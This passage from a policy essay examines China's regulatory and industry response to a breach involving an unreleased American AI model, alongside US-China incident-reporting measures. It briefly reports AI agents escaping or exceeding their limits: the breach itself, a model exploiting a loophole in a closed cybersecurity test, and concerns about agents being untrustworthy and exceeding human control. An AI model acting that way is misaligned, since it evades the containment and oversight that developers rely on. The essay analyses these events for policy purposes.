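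The day after Chen's article appeared, the Cyberspace Administration released version 3.0 of its AI safety framework. It covers autonomous agents and AI-controlled machines such as robots, and lists "loss of control" as a core risk. According to Thorbecke, it also warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and raises the possibility that this could exceed human control. Although these subjects fit the Hugging Face breach well, much of the work on the framework probably began before July, because it updated an existing document and governments do not usually write national frameworks in eight weeks.

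The framework is non-binding guidance, but China already had binding controls on AI before the breach. Companies must put AI services for the public through a government security review and register them before launch. No U.S. federal law requires as much, and Thorbecke uses this to argue that China is no longer a convincing excuse for American inaction.

That argument is right about rules such as pre-release testing, but it only partly addresses Peters and Ernst's worry about how fast China would develop more capable AI. A review before launch may not limit what a company builds in its laboratory. Chen's first concern was political, so some of the reviews may focus more on what a chatbot tells the public than on whether an agent could escape a test. Even if Gallego is right that Beijing will not let agents run wild among its citizens, Ernst is right that it will not pause research.

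The breach involved an unreleased model, so a review of public services might have missed it in China too. The Kill Switch Act has the same weakness, because both approaches regulate AI mainly when a company offers it to customers. The most capable models exist for some time before then, and their developers may test them on dangerous tasks.

The call to speed up came from Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. He said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks", though he accepted the need for balance. This turns a warning about an American accident into a reason to build faster. The reasoning is poor if the aim is safety, since developers can learn from somebody else's accident without causing one themselves.

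Chinese companies have also encountered some of these risks. The security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in a closed environment during cybersecurity testing. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". This makes it harder to treat the Hugging Face breach as a purely American failure.

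China's response combined control with continued development, but the breach did not clearly cause either. The government published new guidance and kept its earlier rules. Chinese companies kept increasing their investment in agents, as they had before July, and Huawei's chairman argued for a faster pace. The state announced no programme to speed up AI development because of the breach. The guidance on losing control is the part of the response most likely to have been influenced by the breach, because it covered such a similar subject.

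The two governments also took a small step together when a Trump-Xi summit produced safety measures that included a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Bessent had promised an AI safety protocol with China in May, two months before the breach, so the idea was not a response to OpenAI's accident. Like the hotline set up after the Cuban missile crisis, the channel does not limit what either country can build. It also works only if both governments answer when the other calls. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the Pentagon tried to use an existing crisis line, and Beijing declined the call.
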